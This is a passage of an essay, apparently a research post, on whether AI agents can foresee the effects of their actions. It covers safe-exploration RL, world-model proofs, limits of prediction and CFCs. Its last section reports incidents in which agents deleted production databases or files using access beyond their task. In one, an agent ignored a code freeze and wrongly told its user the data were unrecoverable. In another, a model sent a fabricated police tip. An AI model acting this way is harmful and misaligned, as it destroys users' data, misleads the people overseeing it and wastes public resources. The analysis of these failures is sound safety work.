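so it collects as much reward $r$ as it can while keeping its expected total cost $c$ within the budget. Separate costs are useful when the designers can't decide how many points a collision should lose. If the reward function is already perfect, they add no information about what is bad, and they usually don't tell the agent which action leads to it. Suppose the robot's owners charge it a cost of 1 for each minute in the cellar and set the budget at 0. By the robot's own calculation, rolling through the far door has an expected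 cost of 0, so it obeys the constraint as it understands it and ends up in the cellar.

The constraint also limits only the average cost per episode. With a limit of 25, an agent that causes a disaster with a cost of 10,000 in one episode out of a thousand, and no cost in the rest, averages 10 and satisfies the constraint.

Designers can supply the knowledge the agent lacks. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule that marks each action in each situation as permitted or forbidden, and the agent chooses only among the permitted ones. This works if the rule is right, but a designer who forbids rolling on from the hall must already know where the door leads.

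In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel suggested a less demanding approach, which Cohen and colleagues summarise as taking only actions that will probably allow a return to the current state. The agent doesn't need a list of hazards, because it can treat any place it might not get back from as suspect. For example, a robot that required a 99% chance of return would stay in the hall if it saw a 5% chance of not getting back from the cellar.

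The robot in the original story would still roll on, because it believes that the door leads to the kitchen and that it can easily return from there to the hall. The rule protects the agent only against traps it suspects. The rule also needs a sensible definition of returning to an earlier state. A robot that has broken a vase can return to the same spot on the floor, so its description of the state has to include the vase. But if the description includes everything, no state ever recurs exactly, and the rule forbids even harmless actions such as boiling an egg.

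*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains why an agent has to consider a hazard well before reaching it. If the agent waits until just before an unsafe state, it may be too late to avoid it. For example, a car moving at full speed a metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. In safe exploration, every policy the agent uses while learning has to be safe for the indefinite future, whereas much work on safe reinforcement learning requires this only of the final policy.

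### How many violations training still involves

The field has long tested its methods in simulated obstacle courses. OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, has virtual robots navigate among hazards, with costs separate from the rewards. Researchers later extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a much faster benchmark on the same model. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, such as pushing a block past obstacles or making a humanoid figure run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and counted the finished agent as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. These are the results for five of the eight methods:

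| Method | How it treats costs | Safe tasks out of 8, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | Subtracts them at a price that rises while the agent is over budget | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| P3O | Adds a penalty that grows when the agent is over budget | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each change of policy so that the expected cost stays in bounds | 6 | 7 | 7 |

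PPOLag looks very good here, although it earns relatively little reward. But these figures describe agents that have already been trained, and several of the methods learn to stay within the budget only by exceeding it during training. PPOLag, for example, increases its penalty for unsafe behaviour only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the constrained methods went over budget during training on the easiest level. On the speed-limit task, P3O exceeded its budget of 25 points per episode by more than 25 points on average. Three of the four methods went over budget on that task while learning, but all four were within it at the end. On two navigation tasks, all four went noticeably over budget. Tomilin and colleagues' explanation is that an agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them." These agents started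 with no knowledge of the world, so the results are weak evidence about better-informed agents, but they show that adding a constraint doesn't by itself let an agent learn about danger safely.

Other recent methods do much better. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports violations close to zero throughout training on robot tasks. Its agents start with a good deal of knowledge about their constraints and their own mechanics. Small violations may still occur when a robot plays air hockey at high speed, because its model omits the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

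*MC-CPO* (2026) trains a small simulated tutoring system. The system violates the paper's constraints in nearly every episode when training does not enforce them. When training does enforce them, the rate falls to near zero, but only "after initial transients", so the system still commits some violations at the start. The unconstrained system earns a return of 0.999 and the constrained one 0.600, which suggests that the reward favoured bad tutoring. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imperfect rewards than about perfect ones.

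*Zero violation* can also be misleading. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent violates its constraints only during an initial estimation phase. The total harm is at most the number of episodes in that phase multiplied by the largest possible violation in one episode. This bound is useful if each violation is small, but if a single violation could be ruinous, the agent might not survive the estimation phase.

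Some methods avoid the dangerous opening phase by giving the agent a safe policy to fall back on. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds that papers of this kind generally achieve zero violations by assuming that the harm in any one step has a known limit and that the safe policy's expected harm is below the allowed level by a known margin. This margin lets the agent experiment. For example, if the allowed expected harm per episode is 25 and the safe policy causes 15, the agent could follow an untried policy with a worst possible harm of 1,000 in 1% of episodes. Expected harm would be at most 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 24.85. The agent would satisfy its constraint, but the full harm of 1,000 could still occur in that 1% of episodes. If a trap could cause unlimited harm, no such experiment would be certain to satisfy the constraint.

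### A safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the fallback more carefully. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a safe but mediocre policy that comes from old data or a simulator. The agent also keeps a set of plausible models of its environment. Before each action, it adds the harm it has already caused in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm it would cause if it took the action and then switched to the safe policy. It takes the action only if the total is below a set limit.

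Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and we ignore discounting. If the forecast for an untried action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent tries it. If the forecast is 16, the total is 26 and the safe policy takes over. The forecast includes a margin for uncertainty, so it is high for unfamiliar actions until the agent has gathered data nearby. As in Moldovan and Abbeel's rule, the agent keeps a way out, but it only has to be able to hand over to the safe policy in time, not return to where it was.

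The agent still experiments recklessly, but only inside its learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, which encourages the agent to look for better policies that never trigger a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the real agent satisfies its constraint in every episode, including the first. They also report that the method outperformed other recent methods in simulation and worked on real hardware.

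This result comes closest of these to learning about danger without suffering it, but it depends on three assumptions. First, the agent must start with a policy that is safe in every world it considers plausible. Second, the environment must change smoothly, so that nearly identical actions have nearly identical results, and the agent must know how smooth it is. That may be reasonable for a robot arm, but it fails at the top of a flight of cellar steps, where moving slightly further can cause a fall. Third, the true dynamics must, with high probability, be among the models the agent considers plausible, which largely assumes that there are no unforeseen effects. If all of a robot's plausible models have a kitchen behind the far door, it will predict little harm from rolling on and never switch to the safe policy, even if the door leads to the cellar steps.

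The designers of the safe policy may have worked out what is dangerous from physics or from records of earlier accidents. The agent can then avoid suffering a danger because someone else understood or suffered it first. Children also learn about many dangers from other people. A commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* observed that toddlers left to explore freely would investigate electrical sockets and moving cars.

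Rohin Shah agreed in the same discussion that an agent can't explore with zero violations unless it has a mentor who already knows how to avoid them. But he thought that some exploration is safe without one. He often tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, because he is confident that they won't poison him. An agent with a good model could likewise experiment when it is unsure how much reward it will get but sure that nothing will go permanently wrong. To do this, it would have to reliably predict the effects of things it has never done.

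## How far the effects of a new action can be worked out in advance

An agent can work out the effects of an action it has never tried by combining what it already knows about the parts involved. Engineers do the same when they use their knowledge of how steel bends and how loads add up to work out whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives across it. The better an agent does this, the fewer things it has to try, and the more plausible it becomes that a capable agent would avoid serious accidents by itself.

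### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably reaches many different goals over many steps must have learned a world model, even if its designers never built one in. This gives some theoretical support for expecting a capable agent to understand its surroundings.

The proof extracts the model by having the agent choose between goals. Suppose we want to know how often it expects a door to stick. We tell it to try the door 100 times and let it choose between the goal that the door sticks at most 30 times and the goal that it sticks more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. We can then work out how often it expects the door to stick by repeating the choice with other numbers and finding where the agent switches goals.

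The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let $n$ be the number of sub-goals in the longest goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that at δ = 0.5 it succeeds at least half as often as that agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next situation, the extracted estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

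For an agent with $n$ = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound gives these figures:

| True probability | Largest possible error, in percentage points | Error as a multiple of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 20 |

The model is good for common events and poor for rare ones. If something happens 1% of the time, any estimate from 0 to about 3% satisfies the bound. Richens and colleagues note that there can be unlikely transitions which the agent isn't required to learn. (It may know about them anyway, because the bound covers only what we can extract from its choices.)

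The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out traps. The bets depend on this assumption, because an agent can't go through a door 100 times if it gets permanently stuck in the cellar the first time.

Later work relaxes other assumptions but keeps this one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Oddly, as he points out, the goals in his version refer to hidden facts, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has.

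*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals, which is more realistic but allows a single bad mistake. The household robot's false belief about the hall door makes 2 of the 18 transition probabilities in the three-room house wrong. In a house with 300 rooms, the same belief would make 2 of 180,000 wrong and would hardly affect the average error.

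So a capable agent probably knows a lot about how its usual environment works, but the proofs establish least about rare events and nothing about irreversible ones. Richens and colleagues argue that learning to act well across the whole real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. They add that where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to do some of its learning while acting.

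### When several models fit the same experience

Suppose a robot looks after a cellar that has a float on a rod. For a year it has seen the float rise and fall with the water level, and now it is considering lifting the float to clean underneath. If the float only registers the water level, lifting it will do nothing, but if the float controls the inlet valve, lifting it will flood the cellar. The robot cannot tell from the year's records which will happen, because both possibilities fit them perfectly.

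Richens and colleagues explain that when two features of a situation change together, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either one causing the other, and that an agent can pursue its goals optimally without knowing which does. However, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises an earlier proof by Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which does well across many changes to the environment itself must have learned roughly what causes what.

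Nayebi points out that even an agent that knows the exact probability of every result of every action can't, in general, work out what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Suppose half of all seedlings die with a new fertiliser and half die without it. The fertiliser might do nothing, or it might save every seedling that would have died and kill every one that would have lived. The records would be the same in both cases, but feeding only the seedlings that look ill would be useless in the first case and could save them in the second.

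Another year of watching the float won't help, because both models predict the same observations, so the robot's choice between them depends on its prior. More computing power won't help either. A different kind of data, such as a wiring diagram or the result of one careful tug on the rod, would immediately show which model is right. Intelligence helps the robot notice the second model and think of a harmless test, but it doesn't supply the missing fact when no such test exists.

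### What a description leaves out

Researchers have studied how to reason about actions since the early 1960s. One difficulty they found is the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to work. A standard example is a car that won't start because someone has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. Another is the *ramification problem*, which is that nobody can list all the indirect effects of an action. Saisubramanian and colleagues include both among their reasons for thinking that some ignorance is unavoidable.

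Indirect effects form chains. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test for language models, includes effects that depend on one another up to four levels deep. For example, a robot pulls a cloth, the cloth moves and a vase falls, water runs into a socket, and the freezer loses power. A designer who checks only the direct effect, the movement of the cloth, will miss the power loss.

An agent can't list an action's effects in every situation, because thirty yes-or-no facts about a room distinguish more than a billion situations, and the action may have a different effect in each. It can instead predict effects from general rules and from what it has learned. The rule that unsupported objects fall covers vases nobody has seen yet, and a system trained on a large share of human writing has probably read that a potato in the exhaust pipe can stop a car from starting. More data and more intelligence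 therefore make effects much easier to predict.

General rules don't let an agent foresee every effect of a new action, because it can only derive effects on things that its model includes. If a robot has no record of a vase, it can apply the rule about falling objects correctly and still not predict that the vase will break. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible precaution. In its system, a language model simulates software environments and treats anything missing from its description as unknown, not as nonexistent. The paper also points out that a description easily falls out of date. When an agent deletes a file, the computer may print nothing, and the effect appears only many steps later, when the agent tries to read the file.

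### Small errors that grow

Even with a complete and correct model, an agent has to measure the present before it can calculate the future. In some systems a small error in the measurement grows exponentially. If the error is $\varepsilon_0$ at the start, then after a time $t$ it is roughly

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast the system pulls similar starting points apart. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the effect famous in the 1960s with a simple model of moving air. If the largest error we can tolerate is Δ, the forecast is useful for $\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon_0)/\lambda$ days. With λ at 0.5 a day, errors double about every 33 hours, and better instruments help as follows:

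| Starting error, as a share of the largest tolerable error | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4.6 |
| 1/100 | 9.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 13.8 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 27.6 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast limit by 4.6 days. A forecast for 100 days ahead would need a starting error about 5 × 10²¹ times smaller than the largest tolerable error. More data extend the limit only slowly, and neither greater intelligence nor more computing power changes λ, the rate at which errors grow.

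This is less of a problem for safety than it sounds. Many systems damp errors instead of amplifying them, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it. Where errors do grow, the agent can often keep measuring and correct its course, if it hasn't done something irreversible in the meantime. It can also predict a range when it can't predict an exact value. For example, anyone can forecast that Oslo won't reach 30 °C on a particular day next January, even though nobody can forecast that day's exact temperature.

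An agent that understands this kind of system will spread its probability over many outcomes, including the bad ones. It cannot predict which outcome will occur, but it has foreseen the bad ones as possibilities and can weigh them as it would any other risk. The robot in the hall, by contrast, made a precise prediction that was wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody can compute

The last limit applies even when the agent knows all the facts exactly. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what computer programs do. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

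The proof assumes a checker that can determine whether any given program will ever delete a file. If we take a program that deletes nothing and add a line at the end that deletes a file, the new program deletes a file exactly when the old one finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether the old program ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

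A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its possible states, but a single kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ of them, too many to check in practice. For some systems, nobody knows how to find out what happens after a million steps without calculating every step. An agent can predict such a system only by running a copy of it. If the agent has only the real system, it can't find out what an action will do without taking it.

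More computing power lets an agent calculate more in practice, but it can't make an undecidable question decidable. However, an agent rarely needs an answer for every possible program. A simple check can establish that a program won't delete any files if it contains no instruction for deleting them and can't call other programs. Checkers in everyday use answer either "safe" or "don't know". Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from avoiding harmful programs by running only those marked safe, though the agent will also refuse some harmless ones. The agent can also prefer actions whose effects are easy to calculate. A more intelligent agent can prove many more useful actions harmless.

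### Chlorofluorocarbons

The history of refrigerants helps show which of these limits matters in practice. In the 1920s, household refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a safer alternative and chose dichlorodifluoromethane, which became the first widely used chlorofluorocarbon (CFC).

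They tested it for the known dangers of the older gases. It didn't burn, it didn't harm guinea pigs at realistic concentrations, and it had a suitable boiling point. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it. By these standards it was an excellent product, and it probably saved lives.

The quality that made CFCs safe indoors caused the damage. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then takes part in a cycle:

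$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2} \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}$$

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged and able to react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops.

Midgley tested CFCs in rooms and on animals, over days. The damage happened tens of kilometres up and took decades, so testing more guinea pigs would not have revealed it. In the early 1970s the chemist James Lovelock, using a very sensitive detector he had invented, found CFCs in the air across the Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that their presence constituted "no conceivable hazard."

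Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina asked where CFCs would end up. Within a few months, they had calculated from known facts about stability, light and reaction rates that the gases would destroy ozone. They worked this out by reasoning alone and published it in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone from CFCs. That was about 44 years after Midgley's demonstration, and industry was by then producing roughly 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

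The calculation was right about the danger, but later models mostly predicted ozone losses of a few per cent over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. The models had missed this because they left out a set of reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar winter. Satellites had also recorded the low values, but the software flagged them as probable errors. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around the 2060s.

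In 1930, it would have taken extraordinary luck to guess that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how the layer forms that same year, and by the mid-1930s chemists were studying how chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone. But nobody could measure traces of CFCs in the air, and production was tiny. Someone could still have asked the more general question of where the gas would go if nothing destroyed it. They would have had no answer in 1930, but they would have had a reason to watch for one as production grew.

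In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished between failing to foresee a result out of ignorance, because the knowledge doesn't exist or would take too much time and effort to get, and making an error with knowledge one has. He observed that a common error is to assume that an action that worked before will work again, without checking whether the circumstances are the same. The robot that expected the far door to lead to the kitchen made this error.

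Midgley's failure was mostly ignorance, but Lovelock's remark looks more like error, since the facts that Rowland and Molina used were largely in print. A more intelligent agent would make fewer errors, so a modern system with Lovelock's data might well have spotted the danger, though it would not have known about the cloud particles. A perfect reward function wouldn't have helped in either case, because everyone involved would have agreed that losing the ozone layer was bad. The trouble was missing data and models that left out the relevant chemistry, and chaos and undecidability had little to do with it.

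### How well present systems predict results

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately AI systems predict what an action will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, gave language models the history of an episode in one of five text environments and asked for the next situation after a given action. A prediction counted only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

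| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | GPT-5, three examples | Small model (Qwen2.5-7B) trained on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 64.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments | 56.8 | 73.1 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures | 17.7 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| Online shop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| Software tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

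The general models could already predict a good deal of what happens in these environments, and three examples usually helped. A much smaller model outperformed them all after training on between 40,000 and 160,000 records from each environment. Some of that gap only reflects wording. A model could get one of the zeros for software tools even if it predicted roughly what the tool does, because nobody could guess the exact text that the tool will return.

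Li and colleagues also had agents carry out tasks in the trained model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. On average, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in that environment for household tasks, but only 67% as often for online shopping. If errors were independent, a model that was 98.6% accurate per step would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about half the time. The household result is better than that, which suggests that many mistakes are harmless.

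These averages are encouraging for routine actions but are much weaker evidence about novel ones. The model was trained on tens of thousands of episodes from the environment in which it made its predictions, and Li and colleagues find that its usefulness depends heavily on how much of the possible behaviour those episodes cover. A model that is right 99% of the time could also be wrong about the few actions that are irreversible.

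Several groups hope to use such predictions as a safety check. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) trains a model to predict how Word, Excel and PowerPoint will respond to an agent's actions, partly because editing or deleting content can have irreversible consequences. The agent can try an action in the model without touching the user's document. *R-WoM* (2025) tested the most basic form of prediction for agents that use computers. Language models saw two observations and had to pick the one that followed the agent's action. The wrong one was always the most similarly worded observation from the same session, so the test was fairly strict. Overall, the models picked correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

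*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, trains a model on a much larger scale than earlier work, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web pages. In one example, the model works out from the size of a table that a program will run out of memory, and predicts the resulting error message. The team reports that its system predicts better than frontier models on the team's own benchmark, which is built from real interactions. Long and colleagues get improvements in nine environments without any training, by giving a language model organised notes on past interactions and having it keep track of what each action has changed. The notes come only from recorded behaviour, so the system still has to guess the effects of an action unlike any in the records.

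In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built 43 small grid worlds whose rules players had to discover for themselves. Players explored freely, without reward, and then had to predict hidden parts of the grid, notice when a rule changed, or reach a target arrangement. The players were 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

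People did better than the models in every environment, though the "human" score is the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem, which makes people look somewhat better than they typically were. In 18 of the 43 environments, the more expensive models did no better than the cheaper ones. People often started an environment again from the beginning and repeated similar actions, as a scientist repeats an experiment, but in 31 of the environments Claude never did this. The models often kept a rule they had learned even when new observations contradicted it.

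Newer models may have closed much of this gap. But the habits that Warrier and colleagues describe would be dangerous in the robot in the hall, which also kept following an old rule in a new place. These habits are errors in Merton's sense, and better reasoning should reduce them.

### Whether unforeseen effects cancel out

An agent that maximizes expected reward might seem able to ignore the effects it does not foresee and choose by those it does. The argument is that if the agent has no idea what an action's unforeseen effects will be, they are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out on average.

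Philosophers have argued about this as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Small actions affect who meets whom and which children are born, so their effects spread over centuries, and we can see only a tiny part of them. Lenman thinks we are therefore clueless about which actions have the best consequences. He doesn't think we can assume that the effects we can't see balance out.

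Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* argues that in some cases the unforeseeable effects of an action can be set aside. Helping someone across a road might delay a driver and lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping is just as likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out, and Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect systematic effects in each direction and nobody knows how to weigh them, so they don't cancel. Her example is a donation to a charity that prevents malaria, which may affect population growth in ways that could be good or bad.

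There are two more reasons to doubt the assumption when agents act on things people care about. The first is that such things are often fragile. A machine might have 20 dials, each with ten settings, only one of which is right. If every dial is right, any change does harm. If half the dials are wrong, changing a random dial to a random new setting does harm 50% of the time and good about 6% of the time. Harm and good become equally likely only when 18 of the 20 dials are already wrong. A hospital, a power grid or a healthy body is more like the machine with most of its dials right, so an agent has a general reason to expect unplanned changes to be bad, even if it can't say what any of them will be.

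Irreversibility matters even when good and bad effects are equally likely. Suppose an unforeseen effect is worth either 1 point or −1 point per step for the next 100 steps. If the agent can undo a bad effect after one step, it gains 100 points half the time and loses 1 point the other half, for an average gain of 49.5. If it can't undo anything, the average is 0. Where a trap is possible, the losses may also be much larger than the gains. The robot in the hall, for example, could have gained 8 points or lost 55.

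This argument doesn't always favour doing nothing. When most things are already wrong, as with a seriously ill patient, an experiment may be well worth the risk, and leaving things alone has unforeseen effects too. The argument also has little bearing on effects centuries from now, where Greaves's balance may hold. But for effects that arrive sooner, an agent can judge whether a change is reversible without predicting exactly what will follow, and this helps it a good deal in deciding whether to go ahead.

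Agents can learn from experience, up to a point, which changes are irreversible. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give later situations higher numbers than earlier ones. Changes that happen equally often in both directions leave the number roughly the same, while changes that only go one way raise it, so a room with a hundred broken vases gets a much higher number than a room with one. The numbers depend on whose behaviour the training records show. If the records came from someone who repairs broken pottery, the network could give broken vases lower numbers than intact ones. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use random behaviour, but acknowledge that it explores complicated environments poorly. The network can learn that breaking a vase is irreversible only if the records contain broken vases, or something similar enough to generalize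 from.

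## What present AI agents show

Agents based on language models now edit files, send messages and run servers, and some have done serious damage on ordinary tasks. To judge what such a case says about perfect reward functions, we need to know what failed. The goal failed if an agent that cared about everything its owners care about would have avoided the harm, even with the same beliefs. The prediction failed if the agent would have avoided the harm had it known what its action would do. The permissions failed if the agent had access that its task didn't require. All three can fail in the same accident. (An agent that knowingly leaves its task to raise a score has the wrong goal, so such cases don't help to settle the dispute.)

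### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Press reports differ in the details. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, for example, describes PocketOS itself as a car-rental business. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted his own account the next day. According to him, this is what happened:

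1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys that let one program use another.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed an access token for this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
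4. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live data. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway have since said the data are back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. So the mistake could be repaired, as low-stakes alignment requires, but 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data would be recovered.

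The permissions clearly failed. Techzine blames the token's broad powers, the lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups. A token that worked only for domains would have stopped the agent regardless of its goals or beliefs.

The agent's prediction seems to have failed as well. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked. If that is true, the agent had a false belief about the dynamics, much like the robot's belief about the far door. But Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so at least part of what the agent needed to know was available. In Merton's terms, this was closer to error than to ignorance.

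The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasoning, because the agent wrote it after it knew the result and Crane had asked for a reason. A language model can write a plausible explanation from whatever is in the conversation, so a different model could probably have written much the same from the same log. The explanation also opens by quoting a rule against guessing, which may be why the agent described its mistake as a guess. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details for the same reason. Anything the agent wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the command and the later explanation.

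The case is also mixed because the agent had instructions to be careful. In its explanation, it quotes a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of files, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, but the rule's purpose covers it. Crane says the rules quoted in the explanation match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules.

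An agent that valued the data as much as Crane did would have read the documentation first unless it was practically certain that the live data were safe. We can't tell from Crane's account whether the agent was that certain and predicted wrongly, gave the data too little weight, or never compared the risks at all.

### Other losses, some of them only alleged

The best-known earlier case is similarly mixed. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. By his account, it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback function restored them. Ignoring the freeze looks like a failure of the agent's goal. Replit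 promised to separate test databases from live ones, which would limit what the agent is permitted to change. The agent was wrong that the deletion was irreversible, but it made that claim only after deleting the data.

A case from September 2026 comes closer to a pure failure of prediction, if it happened as described. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relies on a developer's Reddit post that has since disappeared. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. One job involved clearing out an old test folder. The folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another place on the computer, in this case to the originals. The agent apparently followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands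 on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

By this account, the agent was trying to do what the developer wanted and didn't realize where the junctions led. Caring more about the originals would have helped only if it had made the agent check for such links. Claude's training data very probably included information about Windows junctions, so general knowledge of a hazard isn't always enough to recognise it in a particular folder. The permissions also failed, because they gave the agent write access to files it was supposed to leave alone.

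A case from October 2026 is too uncertain to classify. The Swedish version of the TV show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The channel, TV4, attributes the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 at first claimed to know nothing about an AI agent and later denied that one had acted independently. Nobody disputes that the backup failed or that the raw footage survived.

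Anthropic published two smaller but more useful examples on 9 October 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT describes one in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in an online form and stop before the final confirmation, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another screen first. This is a very small failure of prediction, since a model that knew what the button did would presumably have stopped. But Anthropic also warned that a model's own account of its actions can't reliably establish its motives, and this applies to the PocketOS explanation too.

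In the other example, the same model was tasked with interacting with random web pages, and sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. The model had written the false statement itself, so it could almost certainly foresee that submitting the form would send false information to the police. It needed to give some weight to police time, or to honesty, and better foresight wouldn't have helped much.

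Both faults can occur together. When Anthropic investigated earlier incidents in security tests, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was also willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### Counting side effects on harmless tasks

News reports don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody reports the deletions that go well. In 2026 several research groups gave agents harmless requests under controlled conditions and counted the unwanted effects.

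*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses simulated email, calendars and support tickets. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests routine maintenance of software and servers, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. *SNARE* (2026) tests whether coding agents do more than the user asked. For example, when asked only to move a database to a new format, agents exposed its passwords. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts cases in which an agent completes a programming task correctly but does damage on the way.

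| Study | Size | What counts as a failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
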